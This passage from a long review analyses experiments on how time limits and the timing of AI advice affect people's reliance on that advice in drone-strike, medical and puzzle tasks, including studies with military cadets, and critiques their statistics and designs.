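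The experts gave the AI's estimate more weight under the countdown, a statistically significant difference that Rosbach and colleagues interpret as stronger reliance. But their measure doesn't distinguish moving toward the advice from moving away from it. If an expert first estimates 30%, the AI estimates 50%, and two weeks later the expert estimates 20%, the formula gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.25 even though the expert moved away from it. Hurried estimates were less accurate and probably less consistent between rounds, which would raise the measured weight even if nobody relied more on the AI. In a second analysis that accounts for direction, the AI's weight was also higher under the countdown (0.48, up from 0.41), but noisier first estimates could explain some of that increase too. A group that made both sets of estimates without AI would have shown how much of the increase was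 noise.

Rosbach and colleagues also report that when wrong advice overturned a right judgment, the resulting error was larger under the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19. Chance could easily account for the difference, because each condition had only 19 such cases and the errors varied widely. It is still worth testing whether a deadline makes each mistake worse without making mistakes more frequent, since a yes-or-no measure such as "attack" or "hold fire" would not detect that effect.

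## Experiments that place the deadline before or after the advice

The results of some experiments on deadlines may conflict because their time limits shorten different parts of the decision. A drone operator with fifteen seconds spends some of that time looking at the evidence and some considering the AI's recommendation. A four-second limit could shorten either part or both. With less time for the evidence, the operator is less sure of the answer and has more reason to defer to the AI. If the limit instead reduces the time for the recommendation, the operator may not take it in and would then rely on it less.

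The effect of time pressure also depends on whether participants answer before they see the AI's recommendation. Those in a two-stage experiment do, so they can keep their first answer if they run short of time, while for those in a one-stage experiment, who have not yet answered, the recommendation is the easiest answer to give. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, suggests that hurried people stay close to whichever came first, the AI's recommendation or their own initial decision, a tendency psychologists call anchoring.

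### Less time to look or less time to reconsider

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately limited the time people had before and after seeing an AI's advice. Participants worked on spatial reasoning and counting problems. They first answered each problem alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and had a limited time to give a final answer.

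Giving people less time to answer before they saw the advice did not consistently increase their reliance on it, and the effect depended on the task. When people had less time to reconsider after seeing the advice, they usually relied on it less, because they mostly kept their first answers. These results are nearly the opposite of the increase in reliance that critics of fast targeting fear.

Changing one's mind may take time. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants had no deadline, and their second decision typically took about four seconds. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. A tight limit at this stage would therefore mainly reduce the time spent on disagreements, where the quickest response is to keep the first answer.

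Cao and colleagues measured how often people followed the AI, so the drop may include good suggestions as well as bad ones.

### Advice before or after a first answer

Swaroop and colleagues instead varied when the advice appeared. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens and used a list of symptoms and rules to decide which medicine to prescribe. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw its recommendation straight away, some only after giving a first answer, and some never. A fourth group got a random mixture of these conditions.

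Participants under time pressure saw a timer that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, and those who had given a first answer then got 20 seconds to revise it. The timer ran into negative numbers, so participants could still answer after time ran out. The researchers defined overreliance as giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked either with timers throughout or without any:

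| | No advice | Advice first | Advice after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no timers | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Accuracy, timers | 51% | 74% | 76% |
| Seconds per puzzle, no timers | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per puzzle, timers | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Overreliance, no timers | – | 41% | 36% |
| Overreliance, timers | – | 59% | 44% |

The timers raised overreliance by a significant 18 points when the advice came first, and by 8 points, which the researchers call marginal, when the advice came after a first answer. Hurried people still did much better with advice than without it.

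The measured harm from a deadline was greater when the advice came first, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The two increases differ by 10 points, and the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 8.5 points for that difference.

The measure also counts people who would have given the AI's answer anyway. Hurried people without advice scored 15 points lower, presumably in part because some settled for the second-best medicine. If the AI recommended that medicine, people in the advice groups who would have chosen it on their own were counted as overrelying. Such coincidences should have been about as common among people who answered first, but their overreliance rate rose by only 8 points. Coincidence therefore explains less than half of the 18-point increase, unless the timers also made that group less willing to switch.

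In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on advice that came first was 51% without timers and 56% with them, which was not a significant difference. People who had experienced the timers kept working fast after the timers disappeared. Every Belgian cadet worked under both deadlines, so cadets who had got used to four seconds may also have rushed the fifteen-second trials. The comparison would then understate the effect of the short deadline.

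Without timers, the mixture group, who saw advice first on only some puzzles, overrelied on it more than people who saw it first on all of them, but this difference disappeared with timers. The Belgian cadets received advice in only half of their trials, which may have raised their reliance at fifteen seconds and so narrowed the gap in reliance between the deadlines.

### How early advice could mislead hurried people more

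In *Under Pressure* (2025), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, van Rossum had 74 people judge images resembling QR codes, with advice from an AI or a human adviser that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The analysis used a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as gathering noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of two answers. In this model, the advice mostly moved people's starting point closer to one answer, and had less effect on how they read the evidence.

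A head start affects decisions more when people gather less evidence before deciding. In an example with invented settings for the model, the advice is wrong and the evidence points against it. An unhurried person errs in 5% of cases without advice, and in 8% when the advice gives the wrong answer a small head start. A hurried person who decides after gathering a third as much evidence errs in 27% of cases without advice, and in 54% with the same head start. A deadline could therefore increase overreliance even if it doesn't raise people's opinion of the advice.

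The thesis results only partly fit this. People with enough time tended to go against the less accurate AI's advice. Time pressure weakened that tendency but did not increase reliance on the more accurate AI.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), participants saw the AI's prediction from the start and had between 10 and 25 seconds per case. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, people with more time followed the prediction less closely and relied more on their own knowledge. The researchers also tried giving people 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 when it was confident. A targeting cell could do the same, but its members would then have the least time to catch mistakes the AI makes when it is confident.

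### One clock for both answers

Haduong and Smith asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, a task on which people working alone do little better than chance. A single 30-second limit covered both the first answer and the revision. Participants took an average of 20 seconds under this limit, leaving ten unused, compared with 30 seconds in the untimed conditions.

Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, some also saw the words that had influenced it, and others read a reason written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT could justify either verdict, so wrong advice also came with a plausible reason. Under the time limit, people with either kind of explanation corrected fewer of their mistakes (a lower RAIR) and kept fewer of their right answers (a lower RSR). The drop was significant only with ChatGPT's reasons.

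Haduong and Smith conclude that time pressure made people rely more on the AI, and one participant admitted to going along with it in the timed cases. The lower RSR fits that conclusion, but the lower RAIR does not, since people who deferred more would also have corrected more of their mistakes. Participants seem instead to have become worse at judging when to switch to the AI's answer. In the researchers' statistical model, only the lower RSR was clearly linked to time pressure.

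In another condition, participants lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, yet their accuracy hardly changed, and those without explanations kept somewhat fewer right answers than before. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) similarly reports that people with more to lose deliberated longer but tended to give in to wrong advice more often. Evidently, deliberating longer doesn't always help people resist bad advice. But these people chose to take longer, perhaps because they were unsure, so a commander can't infer from this what happens when hurried staff get more time.

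### Sorting the results by position

The table groups the experiments by the part of the decision that the deadline shortened.

| What the deadline shortened | Experiment | Effect of the shorter limit |
|---|---|---|
| The look before a first answer | Cao and colleagues | No consistent change in reliance |
| The time to reconsider | Cao and colleagues | Usually less reliance |
| Both, with advice after a first answer | Swaroop and colleagues | Overreliance up 8 points (marginal) |
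| Both, with advice after a first answer | Haduong and Smith | Fewer right answers kept, mainly with explanations |
| The whole decision, with advice from the start | Swaroop and colleagues | Overreliance up 18 points |
| The whole decision, with advice from the start | *Deciding Fast and Slow* | Stronger anchoring on the AI |
| The whole decision, with advice from the start | Rosbach and colleagues | More weight on the AI's estimate, but no more right judgments overturned |

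Sorting the experiments by when the advice appeared resolves their most direct contradiction. Time pressure made people rely less on the AI when they were revising an answer of their own, and more when the advice was there from the start. Both results fit the idea that hurried people keep the first answer they have, whether it is their own or the AI's.

Other results fit this pattern less well. The pathology experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues saw the advice from the start, but the countdown did not lead them to abandon more of their correct judgments in response to it. They had estimated the same images two weeks earlier, which may have helped, and most had long experience. The experiments also differ in difficulty and in how strict the time limit was, so the deadline's position is not the only possible explanation for the pattern.

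*Offloading Score* (2026) treats the effect of time pressure as settled, citing "robust evidence" that it increases reliance. To validate a new measure of reliance, the study gave 20 people one hour to build a web application with any AI tools they liked, and gave another 20 four hours. On that assumption, a valid measure should give higher scores in the one-hour group. But the evidence cited includes Swaroop, Haduong and Rosbach, whose results are more mixed. Higher scores in the one-hour group would support the measure only for someone who already accepted that time pressure increases reliance.

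If the effect of a deadline depends on whether it comes before or after the advice, a short deadline should increase overreliance in a one-stage strike decision, because the operator sees the recommendation before answering. The Belgian preprint reports no increase. Its experiment, with 36 people, would probably have detected a rise of 18 points, so an effect as large as the one in the alien puzzles seems unlikely there. But the Belgian trials with plainly wrong advice were easy, whereas the puzzles took more than a minute without timers.

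If the cadets' clock started only when the recommendation appeared, the four-second limit shortened only their time to reconsider. In that case, the results of Cao and colleagues would instead predict no increase in reliance, and perhaps a drop.

### Making people answer or wait first

If hurried people keep whatever answer came first, one remedy is to have them answer before they see the advice. In the alien puzzles, overreliance under time pressure was lower when people answered first (44% instead of 59%). Accuracy was similar, but each puzzle took 14 seconds longer. The benefit was mainly in the half of participants who overrelied most. On hard puzzles, they were right 70% of the time when they answered first and 55% when the advice came first. The other half were about as accurate either way, and faster when the advice came first.

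This comparison was exploratory, but Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first ten minutes who would overrely on the AI in the last ten. A system could therefore require operators to answer before they see the advice only if they are likely to overrely on it.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice gives people no protection when they make the same mistake as the AI. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025) examines how mistaken AI output can falsely confirm pathologists' own mistaken opinions. This should happen more often to hurried people, because they make more mistakes on their own.

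Withholding help also has a cost when time is short. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to play city council members. A company had contaminated the town's water and was offering a settlement. Participants read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay defending their decision, in either 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, could answer questions about the documents. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and references to the documents:

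| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With ten minutes, people who got the chatbot only at the end did significantly worse than those who had it from the start, and 38% of the late-access group reported hardly using it. With thirty minutes, those who got it at the end did better, though no two groups differed significantly. The overall interaction between time and access was clear.

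Having thirty minutes instead of ten added 3.9 points for people who started alone and got the chatbot late, but only about one point for those who had it from the beginning. With thirty minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout also consulted fewer documents while writing than people without it (2.4 against 3.6), and they thought of hardly any more arguments of their own than people with ten minutes. If the same holds for strike decisions, a longer minimum review time will achieve less when the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

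Writing an essay is very different from pressing an approval button, however. The researchers also found no case in testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so the experiment measures what people lose by going without good advice. It cannot show whether starting alone helps them resist bad advice.

Asking for a judgment *after* the advice may have a different effect. In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, Humr and Canan (2024) had 192 people play imagery analysts, 43 of whom were students at a graduate school for military officers. Participants saw pictures in which a simulated AI had labelled and counted objects. The AI was correct 48% of the time, but nobody told them this. One group had to agree or disagree with the AI, while the other only acknowledged its advice. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to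 delegate the decision to the AI in future.

People who had judged the advice were consistently more willing to delegate. The researchers tested this with the law of total probability:

P(delegate) = P(agree) × P(delegate if agree) + P(disagree) × P(delegate if disagree)

The sum from the group that answered the question did not match the delegation rate in the other group, as it would have if the question merely revealed an opinion people already held. Answering the question therefore seems to have changed what people were willing to do. Humr and Canan model this with quantum probability theory, which uses mathematics from physics to represent indecision. A simpler explanation would be that people who have just endorsed a system feel committed to it. Under either explanation, a button marked "I concur with the AI" could make officers more willing to hand over later decisions, although a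 rating of willingness is not evidence of reliance.

The experiment also had seven time settings, from 5 to 35 seconds. These were forced pauses rather than deadlines, because participants could not move on sooner. Lengthening the pause had no consistent effect, and the mismatch between the groups was largest at 5 and 25 seconds.

Another option is to do the checking before the emergency. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared ways of helping pilots choose where to land in an emergency. Pilots decided no faster with a recommendation at the moment of decision than with continuous support during the flight, because they had to verify the recommendation first. With continuous support, they had often chosen an airport in advance.

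When the deadline is very short, the only practical way to get a first answer may be to ask the operator for it earlier, while sensors are still tracking the target. The cadets in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* needed 4.6 seconds on average in moral trials, so a forced first answer would use up a four-second window before the advice appeared.

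## Civilians given random advice in a drone-strike simulation

People also defer to AI advice without time pressure. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave random advice about simulated drone strikes to civilians, who followed it more often than not. Neither of the two experiments had a deadline, although some press coverage suggests otherwise.

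### One destination, step by step

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 135 students, and the second online with 423 American adults. Each participant controlled a simulated drone that visited 12 destinations. At each one, eight aerial photographs of buildings flashed up in succession, for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One of the eight then reappeared without its symbol, and the trial continued:

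1. The participant said whether the image had carried the enemy or the ally symbol, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
2. A robot agreed or disagreed.
3. The participant answered again and gave a new confidence rating.
4. The robot commented on the second answer, for example by repeating its disagreement.
5. The participant fired a missile or withdrew.

The robot disagreed in half of the trials, in a fixed order unrelated to who was right. Participants never found out whether their answers were correct.

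Before the simulation, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so participants couldn't protect civilians by never firing.

### How often people gave way

| | Students, laboratory | Adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
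| Identification reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Identification reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Decision to kill reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

A decision to kill counted as reversed if the participant withdrew from a target they had first identified as an enemy or fired on one they had first identified as an ally.

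UC Merced's announcement, *Study* (2024), gives the accuracy of participants' final choices as about 50%, but that figure covers only the trials in which the robot disagreed with them. Participants kept nearly all their answers in the other trials, so the students' accuracy over all 12 trials fell from 72% to roughly 63%.

If the students' first answers were as accurate in trials where the AI disagreed as in the others, the published figures imply that they reversed about 53% of their right answers and about 72% of their wrong ones after the AI disagreed. They therefore had some sense of when they were wrong, but far more of their first answers were right than wrong, so they still lost more right answers than they gained.

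The online figures are harder to reconcile. If people had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy after disagreement would have been about 45%. Holbrook and colleagues report that people were more likely to reverse wrong answers, which should have raised accuracy above 45%, but it was 41.3%. Perhaps first answers were unusually accurate when the robot disagreed. The exact size of the online drop is uncertain.

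Participants were also less likely to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, and less likely to reverse a decision to withdraw than a decision to kill. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less susceptible to bad advice to do harm than to bad advice to refrain from it. This is somewhat reassuring about strikes on civilians, though someone who withdraws after identifying an enemy may just be reluctant to kill, regardless of the robot's advice.

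The robot's advice was random, but in both experiments people became 16 points more confident when it agreed with them. Those who kept their answer when it disagreed became 8 to 9 points less confident. Students who switched were about as unsure afterwards as before, with confidence at 48 out of 100, so they seem to have accepted the robot's answer without being convinced.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room influenced the students no more than the same figure projected on a screen. Online, the reversal rate was 67.9% with an animated humanoid, 68.9% with a talking machine that looked nothing like a person, and 65.1% when that machine gave its verdicts in a text box. The text-box version is the closest to a military display, and its similar rate means that the robot's charm can't explain the result.

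### Brief evidence is different from a short deadline

The experiments simulated uncertainty but put no time limit on decisions. Each marked image was visible for well under a second, but the unmarked image stayed on the screen for as long as the participant wanted to think. A StudyFinds article in the Houston Herald said the team designed the experiments to simulate the "uncertainty and pressure of real-world military decisions". Holbrook's own description, in the university's announcement, was "high-risk decisions made under uncertainty when the AI is unreliable".

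Brief evidence limits what a person can find out, however long they think about it, while a short deadline can leave them no time to use even complete evidence. An officer who glimpsed a man carrying something into a house has brief evidence even with an hour to decide, and needs another look or another source. An officer with clear footage but only four seconds to decide has a short deadline, and would be helped by more time.

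On the cost-benefit account of checking, Holbrook's participants had no useful check to make, because the symbol was gone and they had only their memory and the robot to go on. We therefore can't tell from their high reversal rates whether hurried people skip checks they could make.

The two conditions overlap in practice, because a deadline that cuts short the first look also leaves a person with poor evidence. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) isolated the effect of a short first look in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 people pairs of face photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked, with no time limit on answering, whether both showed the same person. Participants then saw the result from a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again.

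People changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after a two-second look and in 14.8% after a ten-second look. Their first answers were worse after the shorter look, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more chances to switch. This could explain the difference even if they were no more inclined to defer.

Shorter viewing did not significantly increase the number of system errors that people accepted. But there were only two such errors for each viewing time, so a real increase could easily have gone undetected. On those trials, seeing the wrong verdict reduced accuracy more when viewing was shorter, by 44% of its initial level after two seconds and by 31% after ten.

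In both studies, people were more likely to switch to the system's answer when they were less confident in their own. In the face-matching task, people switched to the system's wrong answer in 33% of trials when they had been guessing and in 7% when they had been "definitely" sure. Holbrook's students had an average confidence of 49 when they switched and 66 when they kept their own answer.

### When switching is reasonable

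The word "overtrust" implies that participants should have known better. Whether they should have depends on what they could reasonably believe about the robot.

Suppose that a person is right with probability *a* and an adviser with probability *b*, and that their mistakes are unrelated. There are only two possible answers, so when they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

Chance that the adviser is right = b(1 − a) ÷ [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)]

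For a person who is right 70% of the time, this gives:

| Accuracy of the adviser | Chance that the adviser is right in a disagreement |
|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 30% |
| 60% | 39% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 79% |

Switching is the better choice whenever the adviser is more accurate than the person. A participant who believed the robot was right 80% of the time should have switched in an ordinary disagreement, but not when they were 90% sure of their own answer, because the robot would then be right only 31% of the time. Participants roughly followed this pattern, switching when they were unsure and keeping their answer when they were confident.

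They also seem to have believed the robot was better at the task. Online participants rated its ability at 3.78 on a five-point scale, where 4 meant "good", and their own at 2.85, just below "fair". People who rated the robot higher relative to themselves reversed more often. However, they gave these ratings after the last trial. By then they had deferred to the robot about four times on average, and some may have rated it highly to justify that.

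Holbrook and colleagues anticipate this defence. They point out that the robot introduced itself as fallible, and that participants might have inferred it was faulty because it disagreed at random half the time.

Neither point is very strong. An adviser can be fallible and still be more accurate than the person it advises. The researchers had also given participants a reason to trust the robot by having it say, falsely, that it was programmed to process this kind of image.

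A person who is right 70% of the time should disagree with an 80% accurate adviser in 38% of trials, or between four and five times in 12. Participants saw six disagreements, which is only about 1.4 times as likely with a random adviser as with an 80% accurate one, so it was weak evidence that the robot's advice was random. Someone who thought they were right just 55% of the time would have expected between five and six disagreements with the accurate adviser, so six would not have seemed odd.

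The experiments demonstrate overreliance, since people abandoned many right answers after wrong advice, but they don't show that people were foolish to do so. Participants assumed the robot was competent without seeing any record of its accuracy, which should worry an army. An officer may make the same assumption about a new targeting system, and in war may not learn for weeks, if ever, which strikes were mistakes.

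It is also unclear whether the effect has much to do with AI, because every participant worked with a robot. People might have deferred just as much to a human stranger who claimed to know about aerial photographs.

### A memory test with lives at stake

Participants had to remember which symbol they had seen. Once they had decided, the moral question was settled, because they were meant to kill enemies and spare allies. No image showed enemies with civilians nearby, so nobody had to decide how many civilian deaths a target was worth. The experiments therefore concern the legal principle of distinction, not proportionality.

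The results are still relevant to strike decisions, because even a firm rule against killing civilians fails when a target is mislabeled. But they can't be applied to the Belgian moral trials, in which the cadets had the facts and had to weigh them.

Holbrook and colleagues say that they did not intend to reproduce military procedures for identifying targets and that their task "could not be described as particularly stressful". They call for more immersive experiments and for participants with relevant expertise, such as soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff.

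The two-thirds reversal rate that press reports often repeat comes from a task set at one level of difficulty. The team tested the images in advance to make sure that people would be unsure enough to have a reason to defer to the advice but confident enough to have a reason to resist it. An easier task would presumably have produced fewer reversals.

### Later experiments with soldiers

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) comes closest to repeating the experiment with soldiers. In that study, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants answered, heard from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

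In the easier rounds, where participants could check every feature against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The denominator appears to be all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. In a statistical model restricted to wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Even these higher rates are far below Holbrook's reversal rates, but the comparison is inexact because some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI and had nothing to reverse.

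Military training may explain why the cadets did better than the public, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. But the cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in untimed practice, while the public identified 52%, which is close to chance. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the public had taken the survey three years earlier, and the groups differed in other ways too. The simplest explanation for the gap between both groups and Holbrook's participants is that both groups could check the aircraft themselves.

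This experiment had time limits of ten or seven seconds, but the rounds also varied in how much of the aircraft was hidden, and Kahn and colleagues do not compare the two limits. It therefore shows that cadets can resist wrong advice under a time limit, but not what effect the limit had.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they learned that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they learned it was still being tested. They treated the AI and the human analyst almost the same. Both results fit the idea that people weigh how accurate an adviser is likely to be, and Holbrook's participants had very little information about their adviser's accuracy.

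A much larger experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found evidence against overtrust. Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky built a replica of a targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if many civilians were likely to die. More detailed information removed the difference.

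The team found no evidence of automation bias, but they compared two sources of advice. Soldiers can be warier of a machine than of a colleague and still approve too many of the machine's targets. To measure overreliance, the researchers would have needed strikes that were plainly wrong and a group that judged them without a recommendation. Shereshevsky himself cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

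The Australian Army Research Centre has also published evidence against a general tendency to defer to AI. In realistic simulations where people had to decide whether to shoot, they did not necessarily consider the AI system's data at all.

Holbrook's laboratory has since moved to emergencies in virtual reality, with smoke, heat and the sound of gunfire. In one of these studies, over half of the participants delayed their evacuation because a robot told them to stay, according to UC Merced's *How I AI*. In that study, humanoid robots were significantly more persuasive than mechanical-looking ones, whereas the difference in the drone task was slight. A fire also creates urgency that the drone task did not. The laboratory would need to give other participants the same instruction without a fire to find out whether the urgency made people more obedient.

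## Cadets given AI advice without an imposed deadline

Military trainees' response to advice seems to depend on what the advice is about. Cadets who had to choose whose lives to save often changed their choice after a recommendation, whereas trainee officers who could see a target for themselves showed no measurable response to an AI label. None of the studies below compares a short deadline with a long one, so they can't show the effect of time pressure, but they give an idea of how much future officers rely on advice without an imposed deadline.

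### An aggressive AI and a conservative one

The Belgian team that ran the deadline experiments also varied the AI's behaviour in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*. Cadets playing drone operators completed one block of trials without AI, one with an "aggressive" AI and one with a "conservative" AI. In moral trials, their decisions changed with the AI's input.

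Each AI had its own block, so influence towards attack couldn't cancel out influence towards restraint, as it could have in the deadline experiment's attack rates. The result makes it less likely that cadets in that experiment ignored the AI in moral trials. But with separate blocks, a cadet could probably tell after a few trials which kind of AI it was, and may have taken its tone as a hint about what the experimenters expected.

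The cadets reported feeling less responsible with both the aggressive and the conservative AI. This suggests that sharing the decision with a machine is enough to make people feel less responsible, whatever it recommends. If people used an AI mainly as an excuse for killing, only the aggressive one should have lowered their ratings.

Temporal binding, the indirect measure of agency, indicated a stronger sense of agency in moral trials than in the other trials. The lower ratings came from comparing work with an AI to work alone, so the two results don't contradict each other. A cadet may feel more agency in a hard decision than in an easy one and still feel less responsible when an AI is involved.

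### Three months with a robot adviser

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested whether advice still influences people who know their adviser well. As part of a course, 62 US military cadets, 19 years old on average, worked with an assistant in a simulated command centre for three months. The assistant, a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21, helped them gather intelligence, check targets and analyse threats.

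At the end, each cadet considered a hypothetical war with five possible outcomes:

| Option | Who dies | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most soldiers, few civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | Soldiers and civilians in balance | 5 million |
| 4 | Most civilians, few soldiers | 5 million |
| 5 | All civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

The cadets first chose alone. Their assistant then recommended, in writing, minimizing total deaths, which meant choosing option 5, and they chose again. The same assistant then recommended minimizing *civilian* deaths, which meant choosing option 1, and they chose a third time.

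After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice, nearly all of them towards the advice. The median choice moved only from option 2 to option 3, so many cadets moved only part of the way. One wrote that having only civilians killed "would make me a monster". After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed their choice again.

Mostly the same cadets changed their choices after each recommendation. Of the 32 who had kept their first choice after the first recommendation, only about six moved after the second, although some of the others could not move further because they had chosen option 1 from the start. Several who resisted the first recommendation cited a rule, for example that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians had not. This fits the idea that firm moral rules limit the influence of advice.

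Of the 30 cadets who moved at first, 14 made a final choice that differed from their original one, which Tossell and colleagues count as a lasting change. But only one cadet in the whole group finished more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start, so at least 13 of the 14 finished more protective of civilians than before they received any advice. Their final choices reflected the influence of the second recommendation rather than the first. The cadets also made all these choices in the same sitting, so the results don't show whether any change lasted beyond it.

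The experiment probably overstates the effect of advice, because no group answered three times without advice. Some people change their mind when they reconsider a hard question, and some take a repeated question as a sign that they should. The order of the recommendations was also fixed, so the second may have been so effective because it matched what the cadets already believed, or because it came last.

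The robot and the human assistant seemed equally persuasive, as 49% of cadets changed their choice after the robot's first recommendation and 48% did after the human's. However, the groups were so small that the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 25 points in the human's favour to about 28 in the robot's. Wolff provides better evidence of similarity, finding that AI and human advice influenced people about equally in both sacrificial dilemmas and everyday moral choices.

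Wolff also found that utilitarian advice had little effect, whereas about half of the cadets responded to it. The response format may explain the difference. On a five-point scale, moving from option 2 to option 3 counts as a change, but in a yes-or-no dilemma, someone who becomes slightly more willing to sacrifice civilians may still answer "no". Similarly, a small shift in how an officer weighs civilian lives would change only close decisions about strikes.

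The cadets' explanations did not predict their behaviour well. One robot-advised cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and others doubted that a program could understand right and wrong. Nobody in the human-advised group doubted their adviser's capacity for moral reasoning, although one called him an idiot and another couldn't remember who he was. Yet the two groups moved towards the advice about equally often. At most 8% of the explanations amounted to "I followed the adviser", so most of those who moved seem to have adopted the adviser's reasons as their own. An officer who does this will not feel that they are simply approving the advice, and it may not look that way to a supervisor either.

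### Labels on filmed targets

An AI system that labels objects leaves more of the decision to shoot to the person. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from 2024 with trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each participant played a gunner using a remote weapon to cover colleagues on a reconnaissance mission from 500 metres away. In film clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger approached or walked past a colleague. The stranger carried a rifle or a camera in one series of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. Participants clicked to shoot or let the clip run out.

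The cadets' orders allowed them to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent, so shooting was right only when the stranger produced a weapon. A third of the clips had correct labels in the style of a commercial military AI system, a third had wrong labels and a third had none.

The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of the first 54 participants. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred it and tested another 27 people. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

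In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that confident soldiers may not take such labels into account. They point out that optimists, who expect the labels to prevent mistakes, and pessimists, who expect soldiers to trust them too much, both assume soldiers will consider them.

These participants had little reason to take the AI's labels into account. A label was as likely to be wrong as right, so it carried no information, and people could often see the mistake in the film. Many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first error. The robot in Holbrook and colleagues' drone task was equally uninformative, but the participants in that study couldn't see its mistakes. The Australian result may therefore mean only that people ignore a system after seeing it make a mistake. The researchers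 suggest that future experiments use labels that are right 80% of the time.

Participants reported some influence, especially in the blurred footage. They said that wrong labels had affected them negatively in 45% of cases and that correct labels had helped in 38%. This influence did not appear in their decisions. Cadets with the robot adviser, by contrast, reported less influence than their choices showed.

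Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also conclude that the trainees hesitated to shoot. They report that in clear footage, decisions were right 96.1% of the time when holding fire was correct, but only 68.9% of the time when shooting was correct. The design had equal numbers of both cases, so overall accuracy should have been about 82%, but it was 77.6%. The figures make more sense if 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire were correct and 68.9% of the decisions to shoot were correct. In that case, nearly a third of the shots were at someone with a camera or a phone.

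The researchers' statistical model supports this second reading. It implies that in clear footage with a wrong label, trainees correctly spared a person with the camera only 32% of the time, probably because the camera had an unusual shape. So the typical mistake seems to have been shooting a harmless person, which a good label should help prevent.

### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

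As in the Belgian deadline experiment, the lack of a significant effect leaves room for a sizeable one. The researchers measured effects in log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the chance of a right decision divided by the chance of a wrong one. For the rifle-and-camera clips, the coefficient for a correct label was 0.00 in clear footage, with a standard error of 0.21, and 0.14 in blurred footage, with a standard error of 0.30. The researchers count a change from a wrong label to a correct one as two steps of this coefficient, so the 95% confidence interval for the change is:

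2 × (coefficient ± 1.96 × standard error)

This gives intervals of −0.82 to 0.82 for clear footage and −0.90 to 1.46 for blurred footage. The table shows these intervals converted to percentages for a stranger in military clothing.

| What the stranger carried | Right decisions with a wrong label | Range compatible with the data for a correct label |
|---|---|---|
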